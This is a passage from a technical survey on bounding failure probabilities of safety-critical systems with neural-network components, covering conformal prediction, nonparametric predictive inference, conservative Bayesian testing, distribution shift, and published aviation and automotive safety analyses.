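Conformal prediction uses the same gaps, with scores in place of the hidden numbers. Developers can see these scores and set the threshold exactly on a calibration score, so any new score in the gap just above it counts as a miss and the uncertainty about that gap disappears. If k of the n calibration scores lie above the threshold, a new case misses with probability (k+1)/(n+1), which is the marginal bound and the upper end of Coolen's range. In the braking example, this probability is 10/1,000. If a part had instead failed 9 of 999 ordinary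 tests, the range for the next test would be 0.009 to 0.010.

*Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, a university lecture by Martin (2022), presents both methods as consequences of exchangeability, but their guarantees differ. The conformal bound holds on average over calibration sets and needs only exchangeability. Hill's assumption concerns the next observation after the analyst has seen the data. Exchangeability does not imply it, and Martin describes the resulting probabilities as posited. If a supplier's modules all fail 1% of the time, those that pass 300 tests still fail their next use 1% of the time, about three times the upper probability of 1/301. For conformally calibrated modules, 1/301 is correct on average for any model.

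### Redundant copies and shared data

If a system contains several copies of one tested part, the copies are exchangeable with the tested ones, and the prediction must account for what each copy reveals about the others. Suppose a part has passed n tests and a system fails only if two new copies both fail. The first copy fails with probability at most 1/(n+1). If it does fail, the record becomes one failure in n + 1 tests, so the second copy fails with probability at most 2/(n+2). The upper probability that both fail is the product,

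2 / ((n+1)(n+2)).

For 300 clean tests, this is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. Squaring 1/301 would give about half that, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because it omits the estimate correlation described in the previous section. This method includes the correlation without a separate correction.

When a calibrated component's threshold is the highest of 300 scores, the same number, 2/(301 · 302), is the exact probability that the component misses both of two new cases. It misses both only if they rank first and second among all 302 scores.

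Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner, in *Nonparametric predictive inference for voting systems*, derive formulas for any system that works if at least k of its m alike parts work. In one of their examples, two parts are tested once each and one fails. Using the estimated failure probability of 1/2, a system of ten redundant parts would fail with probability 1/1,024, but their lower and upper probabilities of system failure are 1/66 and 1/6. The estimate of 1/1,024 does not account for the possibility that all ten parts could have a failure probability well above 1/2.

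For OR gates, the upper probability that at least one of m copies fails after n clean tests is m/(n+m). Applied to the running example, with parts of different types assumed independent, the method gives:

| System | Test record | Upper probability of failure in the next use |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different modules, all needed | 300 clean tests each | 0.033 |
| Ten copies of one module, all needed | 300 clean tests of one copy | 0.032 |
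| Ten copies of one module, all needed | 300 clean tests of each copy | 0.0033 |
| Two different redundant parts | 300 clean tests each | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two redundant copies of one part | 300 clean tests of one copy | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The first row equals the marginal bound for ten calibrated modules.

Redundancy can greatly reduce the testing these formulas require. Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner calculate how many failure-free tests are needed for a lower probability of 0.99 that a system works, if at least eight of its parts must work. A system with exactly eight parts needs 792 such tests, one with nine parts needs 77, and one with ten parts needs 33.

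The dependence through shared data also affects which spare parts are worth adding. Coolen describes a system with two subsystems and two types of part. Type A passed both of its tests, and type B passed one of two. The lower probability that the system works is initially 0.664. If designers add spare parts one at a time, the first ten should all be of type A, which raises the lower probability to 0.950. The eleventh should be of type B, because the system is by then so redundant that it would probably fail only if type A were much worse than its two tests suggested, and another type A part would not help in that case.

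*Nonparametric predictive inference for system reliability using the survival signature* (Coolen, Coolen-Maturi and Al-nefaiee, 2014) extends the method to any coherent system. The survival signature is a table of the probability that the system works, given how many parts of each type are working. Once engineers have calculated it for a design, they can combine it with any set of test data. The method assumes that parts of different types fail independently, so it does not cover a common cause that affects both a camera and a lidar.

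The formula for redundant copies can also be wrong for learned components, because it treats the two copies as separate trials whose failures are linked only through the unknown quality of the part. Two copies of one neural network that receive the same image give the same answer, so they always fail together. The upper probability of a joint failure after n clean tests is therefore 1/(n+1), not 2/((n+1)(n+2)). With 300 tests, that is 0.0033, about 150 times what the redundancy formula gives.

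## Sample size, operating time, changed conditions and missing failure modes

The methods described so far combine evidence developers already have about each component. A better calculation cannot make up for too few test cases, a probability in the wrong unit, roads that differ from those in the calibration data, or a cause of failure missing from the tree.

### How small a probability can tests support?

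After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. A marginal conformal bound cannot go below 1/(n+1), because at least one of the n+1 possible ranks has to count as a miss. Some official targets are far below what either formula can give with a practical number of tests. Under aviation guidance, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in 10⁹ flight hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence through failure-free operation would take about 3 × 10⁹ hours, which is 340,000 years for one aircraft flying around the clock, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000.

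In 1993, Butler and Finelli made this argument for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission and calculated how long a test would take to produce one failure if the software just met that target.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
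| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that tests can rarely include more than ten copies. One failure would also be too little data for a reliable conclusion.

Developers might instead extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as they fix faults. Butler and Finelli tested this idea on published data for six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

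Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes' rule to reach a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the assessor has no strong prior belief about it, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is about one half. An even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours therefore requires 10⁹ hours of earlier operation without failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that an assessor can scientifically justify "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at the most demanding safety level, while another recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability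 this way.

### Redundancy as a way around the limit

An AND gate with independent inputs multiplies their probabilities, so two modest bounds can give a very small one. If two detectors miss independently, each with probability at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, they both miss with probability at most about 10⁻⁹. Calibrating each detector separately takes only about 32,000 cases. Calibrating the pair on joint misses takes 10⁹ cases but doesn't require assuming independence.

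Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that run once a second and vote. Each fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per run. If the versions fail independently, the system fails with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, they put the hourly probability between 0 and about 1%. The linear program from the section on dependence lowers the upper bound to about 0.5%, which is 500,000 times the value under independence.

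Testing the versions together does not solve the problem, because measuring how often two fail at once takes as long as testing the system itself. The system fails whenever two versions fail at once, so a system failure probability below 10⁻⁹ requires every pair to fail together less often than that. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the developers might then conclude that the versions are independent. They would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, over 300 times too low.

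### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian inference

Developers usually know something about a system before testing it, for example that they have separately verified its simple safety monitor. A Bayesian calculation can use this knowledge, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor gives only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most an engineering goal ε. The method then finds the least favourable result that any prior consistent with the statement can give.

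Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. Let θ be the prior confidence in the goal, and let p be the bound that the assessor wants to claim. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that the failure probability is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

This worst case puts all the good systems exactly at the goal and all the others just above p, which makes the two groups as hard to tell apart as possible. For 95% confidence, the required number of tests is about

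n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues use the 2013 fatality rate of US drivers, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, as the bound to claim, and a rate a hundred times lower as the engineering goal.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| None used (classical limit) | 275 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The formula shows why high prior confidence greatly reduces the test miles needed. If an assessor is already 90% confident, the tests only have to raise that to 95%. If the prior confidence is below about 49%, this method needs more miles than the classical one. The Bayesian 95% is also a degree of belief, not a confidence level.

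The method cannot support any bound below the engineering goal, however long the test. It also helps little with the aviation target. An assessor who is 90% confident in a goal of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour would still need 8 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, about 95,000 years, to claim 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence. A feasible test would barely change the assessor's initial 90% confidence, so the claim would depend almost entirely on the evidence behind the prior.

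A single failure can reverse the conservative method's advantage over a uniform prior. To claim a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile after one fatality, a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. After a fatality, the worst case is that good cars are almost perfect, with a rate at the floor that Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, so one fatality is strong evidence that the car is not one of them. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the requirement falls to about 2.2 billion miles. An assessor using this method should therefore justify the floor as carefully as the goal.

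The worst-case prior also depends on what the assessor wants to claim. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the lowest possible probability that software handles its next m demands without a failure. Suppose the engineers of the ten-module system are 90% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and it then passes 300 system tests. Their formula gives a probability of at least 94.5% that the next 300 uses are all free of failures. An assessor who reused the prior that is worst for the claim "the failure probability is at most 1%" would get 96.5%, which is too optimistic.

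### From failures per decision to failures per hour

Failure-rate targets for vehicles and aircraft are usually set per hour, while a conformal bound applies to one decision. If a component makes K decisions an hour and each fails with probability p, the expected number of failures per hour is Kp. A detector that processes 30 frames a second makes 108,000 decisions an hour, so a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ per frame means about 11 missed frames an hour. A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require a miss rate of about 10⁻¹⁴ per frame.

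The average of 11 missed frames holds whether or not the frames are independent, but the probability of an accident depends strongly on how the misses are grouped. One missed frame is usually harmless because the next arrives a thirtieth of a second later, while missing an obstacle for two seconds may be fatal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a binary Markov model of software failures with two parameters, the overall failure probability and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. Under this model, a detector that misses 10⁻⁴ of all frames misses an obstacle in 60 consecutive frames, or two seconds, with probability 10⁻⁴ · λ⁵⁹.

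| Probability that the next frame is missed too | Probability of missing all 60 frames |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 (independent frames) | 10⁻²⁴⁰ |
| 0.9 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.99 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ |

Salako and Zhao explain why software failures tend to cluster. Inputs change gradually, so a system that enters a region of inputs it cannot handle may stay there for some time. An error can also corrupt the software's internal state and cause further errors. Both mechanisms apply to a camera approaching an obstacle it does not recognise.

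Treating frames as independent also exaggerates the sample size. Suppose a three-hour test drive contains 20 encounters with obstacles and no missed frames. Counting 324,000 independent frames gives a 95% limit of 9 × 10⁻⁶ per frame. The limit that applies to the event in the fault tree is 0.14 per encounter, based on the 20 encounters.

Developers can calibrate on encounters by giving each one a single score. For a detector, this could be the lowest frame score while braking can still help. That score exceeds the threshold only if the detector misses in every one of those frames. For a part that can cause harm through one bad frame, the highest frame score is the right choice. In either case, 999 encounters give a sample of 999, however many frames they contain.

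The hourly rate also depends on how often encounters happen. If a situation that requires emergency braking arises once in 1,000 hours, the braking example's top-event probability of 0.0101 becomes a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The frequency of such situations is also an estimate. If ten occur in 10,000 hours of driving, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is 17. Using that limit multiplies the hourly rate by 1.7, before any correction for combining two limits.

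Rare demands make testing more feasible. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing could produce the one failure in their earlier example in 1.3 years instead of a million. They consider this unrealistic for real-time systems, which usually need longer to process each input when inputs are rare. For emergency braking, the tests would also have to be simulated encounters, so the bound would apply to performance in the simulator.

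#### Doubts about independence

Salako and Zhao apply conservative Bayesian inference when an assessor suspects that successive tests are correlated but does not know by how much. They assign a prior probability φ to positive correlation. Surprisingly, beyond some point, further failure-free tests lower the assessor's confidence.

A good system might fail independently once in 100,000 demands, while a bad one fails ten times as often but only in extremely long runs of failures. The good system has only a 0.005% chance of passing a million tests without a failure, but the bad system could easily do so because it may not have entered its failing phase yet. A clean record is therefore evidence for the bad system. Isolated failures are evidence against clustering, so they can leave the assessor more confident than a perfect record would.

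The problem is smaller if the software might have no faults at all, since fault-free software always passes. As the tests continue, the confidence that the failure probability is at most b then approaches

θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ),

where θ is the prior confidence that there are no faults. With θ = 0.7 and φ = 0.1, it never exceeds 87.5%, however many tests succeed. To get beyond this, the assessor needs evidence about the dependence itself, for example from tests on separate drives.

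#### What the log records

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They count each decision of the monitor as one case, not each camera or lidar sample, and admit that independence between decisions is "only approximate, at best". In one of their illustrations, 50,000 decisions include two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an analyst could not tell how many were missed dangers. The 95% upper limit on missed dangers per decision is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ if two of the failures were missed dangers and 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ if all four were.

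Salako and Muhammad find that even worst-case assumptions about such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims in conservative Bayesian inference. Their method also assumes the labels are correct. After an intervention, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so the label has to come from a simulation.

### When operation differs from calibration

Changed operating conditions break the exchangeability behind the conformal guarantee. A common measure of the change is the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event in calibration and in operation. With a fixed threshold, a miss is such an event, so its probability can rise by at most d.

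In the braking example, d = 0.01 raises each component's marginal bound from 0.01 to 0.02. If the components still fail independently, the tree then gives 0.0204, about twice the original 0.0101. But changed conditions can also make failures coincide, and without independence the bound is 0.04.

Developers can do better by applying the distance to the whole system. The top event is also an event, so if d describes complete situations, including everything that all the sensors see, its probability rises by at most 0.01. This gives 0.0201 without any assumption about dependence in the new conditions. For the calibrated variant of the ten-module example, the difference is much larger:

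| d = 0.01 | Braking example | Ten modules, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| No change in conditions | 0.0101 | 0.033 |
| Added to each component, independent failures | 0.0204 | 0.126 |
| Added to the top event | 0.0201 | 0.043 |

The developers cannot justify the last row with distances measured separately for each component, because the situations as a whole may have changed more than any one component's inputs did.

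If the total variation distance d between the old and new conditions is 0.01, a joint miss bound of 10⁻⁴ becomes 0.0101, and more calibration data cannot bring it below 0.01. For rare events, the ratio between new and old frequencies is often more useful. If no type of situation becomes more than r times as common, no failure probability rises by more than a factor of r.

The fog example from the section on dependence shows the difference. Each detector misses 30% of obstacles in fog and 0.41% otherwise. Suppose fog rises from 2% to 4% of situations, so that d = 0.02 and r = 2.

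| | Before | After | Bound from d | Bound from r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector misses | 0.0100 | 0.0159 | 0.0300 | 0.0200 |
| Both detectors miss | 0.0018 | 0.0036 | 0.0218 | 0.0036 |

The ratio gives no finite bound if operation includes a situation that never occurred in calibration, such as the first snow. The total variation distance d still gives one. If 1% of operation takes place in new conditions and the rest is unchanged, d is at most 0.01.

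*Conformal Prediction under Lévy–Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates small changes from large ones with two numbers, one for how far most scores may move and one for the share of cases that may change arbitrarily. Suppose the path predictor's errors may grow by up to 0.2 metres, and 0.5% of cases may change in any way. To keep the miss rate at 1%, the developers take the 995th smallest of the 999 scores instead of the 990th and add 0.2 metres.

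All these methods require the developers to know how much conditions have changed. This is difficult to estimate from unlabelled images, and with a labelled sample from the new conditions they could recalibrate instead. The bounds are therefore most useful for planning, such as using the fault tree to decide how much snow is acceptable before the car has to hand over control.

#### Transferring test results to a new city

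In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor accounts for changed conditions by stating how confident they are that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city, enough to support the human-driver claim there given 90% prior confidence in the goal. The company then wants to make the same claim in a second city.

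| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed there |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the second city needs more miles than the first did, because the assessor's confidence in the engineering goal applies only to the first. More driving in the first city reduces the miles needed in the second, but only up to a point. After that, the required mileage rises again, because the first city's record fits increasingly well with the possibility that the first city is exceptionally easy and the second is not.

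The same calculation applies to a software update, with the old and new versions in place of the two cities. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that testing for a reliability claim use the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues' method relaxes this rule only as far as developers can justify their confidence that the new version is no worse. Even if that confidence is justified, a retrained detector with a new threshold loses its old calibration guarantee and needs to be recalibrated.

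### Causes that the tree leaves out

If causes missing from the tree can also produce the top event, the true probability of that event may exceed the tree's result by up to the combined probability of the missing causes. Bounds on the failure probabilities of the listed components do not limit this excess.

The best-known dispute about missing failure modes concerned the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. A group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and reported in 1978. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study greatly understated their uncertainty. It considered a complete fault tree impossible in principle, and said analysts should instead show with reasonable assurance that the omitted contributions are small. In early 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement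 of the study's executive summary.

Coolen uses the lower and upper probabilities from the previous section to bound the probability that the next failure has a cause missing from the record of past failures. Suppose a manufacturer has recorded 200 failures of a product, with five different causes. The upper probability that the next failure has a new cause is 5/200. The lower probability is zero, since the record contains no evidence that further causes exist.

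| What the manufacturer knows | Upper probability that the next failure has a new cause |
|---|---|
| 200 failures, 5 causes | 5/200 |
| 200 failures, 25 causes | 25/200 |
| 200 failures, 25 causes, at most 40 possible | 15/200 |
| Two named causes, neither seen yet | 2/200 for either of the two |

A longer list of observed causes raises the bound, because it suggests many ways to fail. The figures are probabilities given that a failure occurs, so they must be converted for use in a fault tree. If unlisted causes account for at most a share u of failures, the total failure probability is at most the tree's result divided by 1 − u. With u = 25/200, the braking example's 0.0101 becomes 0.0115.

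Safety-critical systems rarely have 200 failures on record. If a car has had four failures with four different causes, the upper probability that the next failure has a new cause is 4/4, which gives no information. Near misses and failures in simulation are more common, but they may have a different mix of causes from real accidents.

An analyst can account for causes missing from the tree by adding a basic event "any other cause" under the top OR gate and estimating its probability from tests of the complete system. Suppose the developers run the complete car through 2,995 braking encounters and it fails about 30 times, as the tree predicts. If they can trace every failure to a detector or the path predictor, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure from other causes is 0.001, and the top-event bound rises from 0.0101 to about 0.011. This limit covers only causes that can arise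 under the test conditions, so summer tests give no limit on the probability of failures caused by snow.

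## Published safety analyses with learned components

Engineers have begun to include neural networks in formal safety analyses of aircraft and cars, and each analysis needs a failure probability for the network. Some derive this probability from learning theory, and others estimate it by counting detections and misses. One starts from the acceptable accident rate and calculates how often the network may fail. None of the analyses described here uses a conformal bound in a fault tree, although one would need only a few changes to do so.

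### Bounds on a network's average error

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using generalization error bounds in hazard analysis. Generalization error is a model's average error on new cases from the same source as its training data. A typical bound has the form

true error ≤ error on the training data + f(H, D, δ)

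and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here H is the set of models that training could have produced, D is the training data, and f is a margin that usually grows with the complexity of the models and shrinks with more data. The engineer would use the right-hand side to calculate the component's failure probability, add the chance that its computer breaks down, and carry the total through to the probability of the hazard. That probability must not exceed the tolerable hazard rate set for the system.

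The proposal contains no worked fault tree or numbers, and its main obstacle is the margin f. Kaindl and Kramer report that bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured error, although the bounds ranked models in roughly the right order. Testing on fresh cases avoids this problem because a Clopper–Pearson limit does not depend on the model's complexity.

If the bound is too high, their procedure has the developers add training data, including rare and difficult cases, and start again. Kaindl and Kramer warn that the added cases can make the data unlike real operation, which would invalidate the bound. Repeated testing also raises the chance of accepting an inadequate model, even with fresh test data. Suppose ten successive versions of a model are all slightly worse than required, and the developers test each on new cases with a 95% confidence bound. The chance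 that at least one version passes is then up to 40%. The developers can prevent this by fixing the number of rounds in advance and dividing the permitted error probability among them.

#### Neural networks in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, ran two joint projects on neural networks in aircraft. The first studied a system that guides a landing aircraft by camera. EASA described the resulting report as a first major step towards "learning assurance", a process for justifying trust in a trained model. In the second, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, examined a camera system that detects other aircraft. They classified its failures by severity:

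| Failure | System advises a pilot | System flies autonomously |
|---|---|---|
| Detection fails and the system reports it | minor | minor, or hazardous if another aircraft is a threat |
| Detection fails unreported, no threat nearby | major | hazardous |
| Detection fails unreported, threat nearby | hazardous | catastrophic |

Aviation rules require more severe failures to be less likely, so the same network must meet a much stricter target when no pilot is monitoring it.

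The evidence for the network is again a bound on its average error, equal to the error measured in development plus a margin for unseen data. The public version of the report omits the fault tree and the analysis of the tracking software for confidentiality, so it gives no failure probability for the whole system.

Cima and colleagues discuss dependence between errors in successive images. The tracking software combines the network's outputs over time, and the usual methods for this assume that errors in different images are uncorrelated. Some errors are isolated and may disappear when a single pixel changes, so the next image is no more likely than usual to be wrong. But if the aircraft has entered conditions that the training data barely covered, the next image probably gives a wrong answer too. Cima and colleagues recommend measuring the average error separately in different parts of the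 operating range. They also warn against reading a network's confidence score as a probability. A network may report 70% confidence and be right much less often than that, so an analyst should not enter such scores as basic-event probabilities without checking them.

The error bound applies only to conditions like those in the data. Cima and colleagues therefore include a monitor that flags unfamiliar images, and they ask developers to quantify how often it misses one. Such a miss should be a separate basic event in the fault tree. If 1% of flying time involved unfamiliar conditions and the monitor missed a tenth of them, the network would operate without an error bound 0.1% of the time. More test data from familiar conditions would not reduce that figure.

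In a related project for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe Daedalean's landing system in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. Their list of failures includes missing a runway that is in view, losing track of it, and reporting a position whose error is larger than the stated uncertainty can explain. They draw fault trees for two failures that the system does not report to the pilot, loss of landing guidance and wrong guidance. They class wrong guidance as major when a pilot is watching and as catastrophic when the landing is autonomous.

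Balduzzi and colleagues also measure how long the network's errors persist from image to image. This affects the sample size as well as the tracking software, because 10,000 images with errors correlated over about 50 images count as only about 200 independent ones. Their two test flights included eighteen approaches. Even if none had failed, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability per approach would have been 0.15. The flights could show that the system works in the air, but a small failure probability has to be supported by the larger image datasets and the assumptions that connect them to a landing.

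### Working down from a safety objective

An analyst can also run the calculation in the other direction to find how good the network has to be. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for an aircraft emergency braking system. The system uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the crew if they approach a restricted area. Pai analyses only the warning, and the hazard is that the system gives no warning when a sign is present.

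1. Pai takes the system and its failure budgets from a 2024 study by Dmitriev and colleagues. The severity of the hazard is minor, which allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. The top event occurs if the cockpit warning display malfunctions, other hardware fails or the sign detection fails. Following aviation practice, the tree omits errors in conventional software.
3. The budget for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. With two signs per flight on average, this leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.
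4. The network examines 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if at least six of them show a detection. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images.
5. If the network misses the sign in each image independently with probability p, the system fails with probability

Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12.

This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds the requirement down to 0.1 for a safety margin, which gives a system failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

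The permitted miss rate depends on how many misses suppress the warning:

| Misses in 12 images that suppress the warning | Largest permitted miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.17 |

A system that needs fewer detections can tolerate a worse network, but it will probably give more false warnings, a problem Pai leaves for later work. Dmitriev and colleagues had allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with the third rule. Pai criticises their Poisson approximation. The exact formula gives a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ for that rule and miss rate, twice the objective.

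Another of Pai's requirements limits the share of missed images in any one set of 12 to 0.187, one standard deviation above the mean. That limit is too strict to apply to every set, because a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed it in 11% of sets by missing three or more images.

#### Twelve images of the same sign

The calculation turns a requirement of 2 in 10,000 into one of 1 in 10, which is far easier to test. The easier requirement depends entirely on the assumption that the 12 images are independent. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, with 85 metres of visibility, three seconds for the pilot to react and the assumed braking power, the system has about 1.2 seconds to collect the images. Anything that hides the sign in the first image, such as low sun or a parked vehicle, is likely to hide it in the twelfth.

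Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent but considers the requirements valid anyway. One argument is that a real network's behaviour lies somewhere between always right and always wrong, as random misses do. But this does not show that the real network is at least as good as one that misses images at random. Suppose 1% of signs are hard to see, and the network misses 70% of their images and 9.4% of the images of other signs. The average miss rate is still 10%, as required, but the system fails to confirm a sign with probability 0.0089, which is 44 times the objective. If the network missed either all 12 images of a sign or none of them, the failure probability would be 0.1, or 500 times the objective.

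The other argument is stronger. Pai uses the independence assumption only to set the requirements, and says developers must verify them on realistic, correlated images. Verification must then include the original requirement of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, since a network can meet the 10% requirement and still fail this one. Showing directly that a network meets the original requirement, with 95% confidence, takes about 15,000 approaches without a failure.

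Pai calculates a much smaller amount of data for the miss rate per image. The number of independent images needed is

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the permitted gap between the measured and the true miss rate, and δ is the probability of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001, this gives 26,393 images. Pai describes the formula as pessimistic. An exact binomial limit would need only about 6,600 images to show, with 99.9% confidence, that a network with a measured miss rate of 10% has a true rate below 0.112.

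Neither number measures how often seven of 12 images fail together. If the 26,393 images came in complete sets of 12, they would cover about 2,200 approaches. Even if the system had confirmed the sign on every approach, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability would be 0.0014 per sign, about seven times the objective.

#### The same tree with a conformal bound

The closest published method that Pai mentions is by Scheerer, Take and Klamroth (2024), who use conformal prediction to derive lower bounds on a neural network's reliability. A lower bound on reliability gives an upper bound on failure probability, which could be used directly as the probability of a basic event. But their method assesses a single component, whereas Pai derives the component's target from the system.

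The developers can combine the two methods if they calibrate on whole approaches, as in the earlier discussion of braking encounters. In each approach, the system confirms the sign if the sixth-highest of the 12 confidence scores reaches the threshold. The developers therefore record the sixth-highest score of every calibration approach and set the threshold at the lowest of these scores. With 4,999 approaches, the marginal bound on the probability of a missed sign is 1/5,000, which equals Pai's objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴. A 95% calibration-conditional bound of the same size requires about 15,000 approaches.

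The 12 images need not be independent, but the approaches must be exchangeable with future ones, so recordings from a few airports would not be enough. A low threshold causes more false warnings. One calibration approach in which the sign was barely visible could lower the threshold so far that the system warns at almost any sign-shaped object. The developers would then need a better network or would have to allow more missed signs. The other inputs to Pai's tree enter through an OR gate, so the analyst can add their probabilities to the conformal bound.

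### Failure rates that depend on the situation

Both Pai's 10% and a conformal bound are averages over all operating conditions. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) treat a quantitative requirement as a contract that guarantees a certain level of performance as long as the component's inputs meet stated assumptions. They use subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain beliefs, to express how well the evidence supports the guarantee. According to Pai, their work suggests that this approach could help engineers choose target values that meet the system's safety objectives, but does not explain how.

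Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, extend the contract to separate situations, such as rain at night or fog at dawn. For a situation with r successes and s failures, they calculate

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

With the default setting, the expected success probability after r successes and s failures is the belief plus half the uncertainty, or (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). This is the posterior mean under a uniform prior, so the success probability in each situation in effect has a Beta(r + 1, s + 1) distribution. The uncertainty depends only on the number of cases, r + s.

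They first simulated 5,000 decisions in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached those rates, which confirms the arithmetic when the method's assumptions hold. They then tested an object detector on the 10,000 validation images of a public driving dataset and counted how many of the labelled people it found. The last column below adds the Clopper–Pearson limit.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected miss rate | 95% upper limit |
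|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

A safety case that used only the first row would hide the failure in fog, which affects 22 of the 24,650 people. With so few cases, changing the prior from pessimistic to optimistic raises the expected detection rate in fog from 0.22 to 0.28, but leaves the daytime rate almost unchanged.

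These miss rates are not hazard probabilities, because they include distant and half-hidden people who pose no immediate danger. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that missing a nearby pedestrian is much worse. They also treat each person as a separate trial, although several people in one foggy image share the same conditions. The effective sample is therefore probably smaller than 22, and the true limit higher than 0.91.

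#### Is the combined estimate more honest?

Herd and colleagues also combine the situations into one overall estimate, weighted by how often each occurs. It has the same mean as the simple total but 21 times the variance, and they conclude that the simple total can be overconfident. The larger variance corresponds to a sample of about 1,150 people instead of 24,650, but it raises the 95th percentile of the miss rate only from 0.352 to about 0.37.

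The simple total is also probably valid. If the people in the sample are independent draws from the car's actual operating conditions, the total is an ordinary binomial count, however much the miss rate varies between situations, and its narrow interval is correct for the overall average. The interval becomes misleading when the car drives in a different mix of conditions, or when someone uses the average to judge a single foggy morning. The separate estimates help in both cases, because an analyst can reweight them or restrict where the car may drive.

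If the car's situation is uncertain, the method divides each observation among the candidate situations, for example counting it as 0.8 clear weather and 0.2 fog. This can bias the results permanently. Suppose that clear weather and fog are equally common, that their true miss rates are 10% and 50%, and that the car always assigns 0.8 to the correct situation and 0.2 to the other. With unlimited data, the estimates settle at 18% and 42%. The stated uncertainty shrinks towards zero, but the miss rate in fog is still underestimated. Herd and colleagues found a similar effect when they deliberately mislabelled cases, although the ranking of situations by risk did not change.

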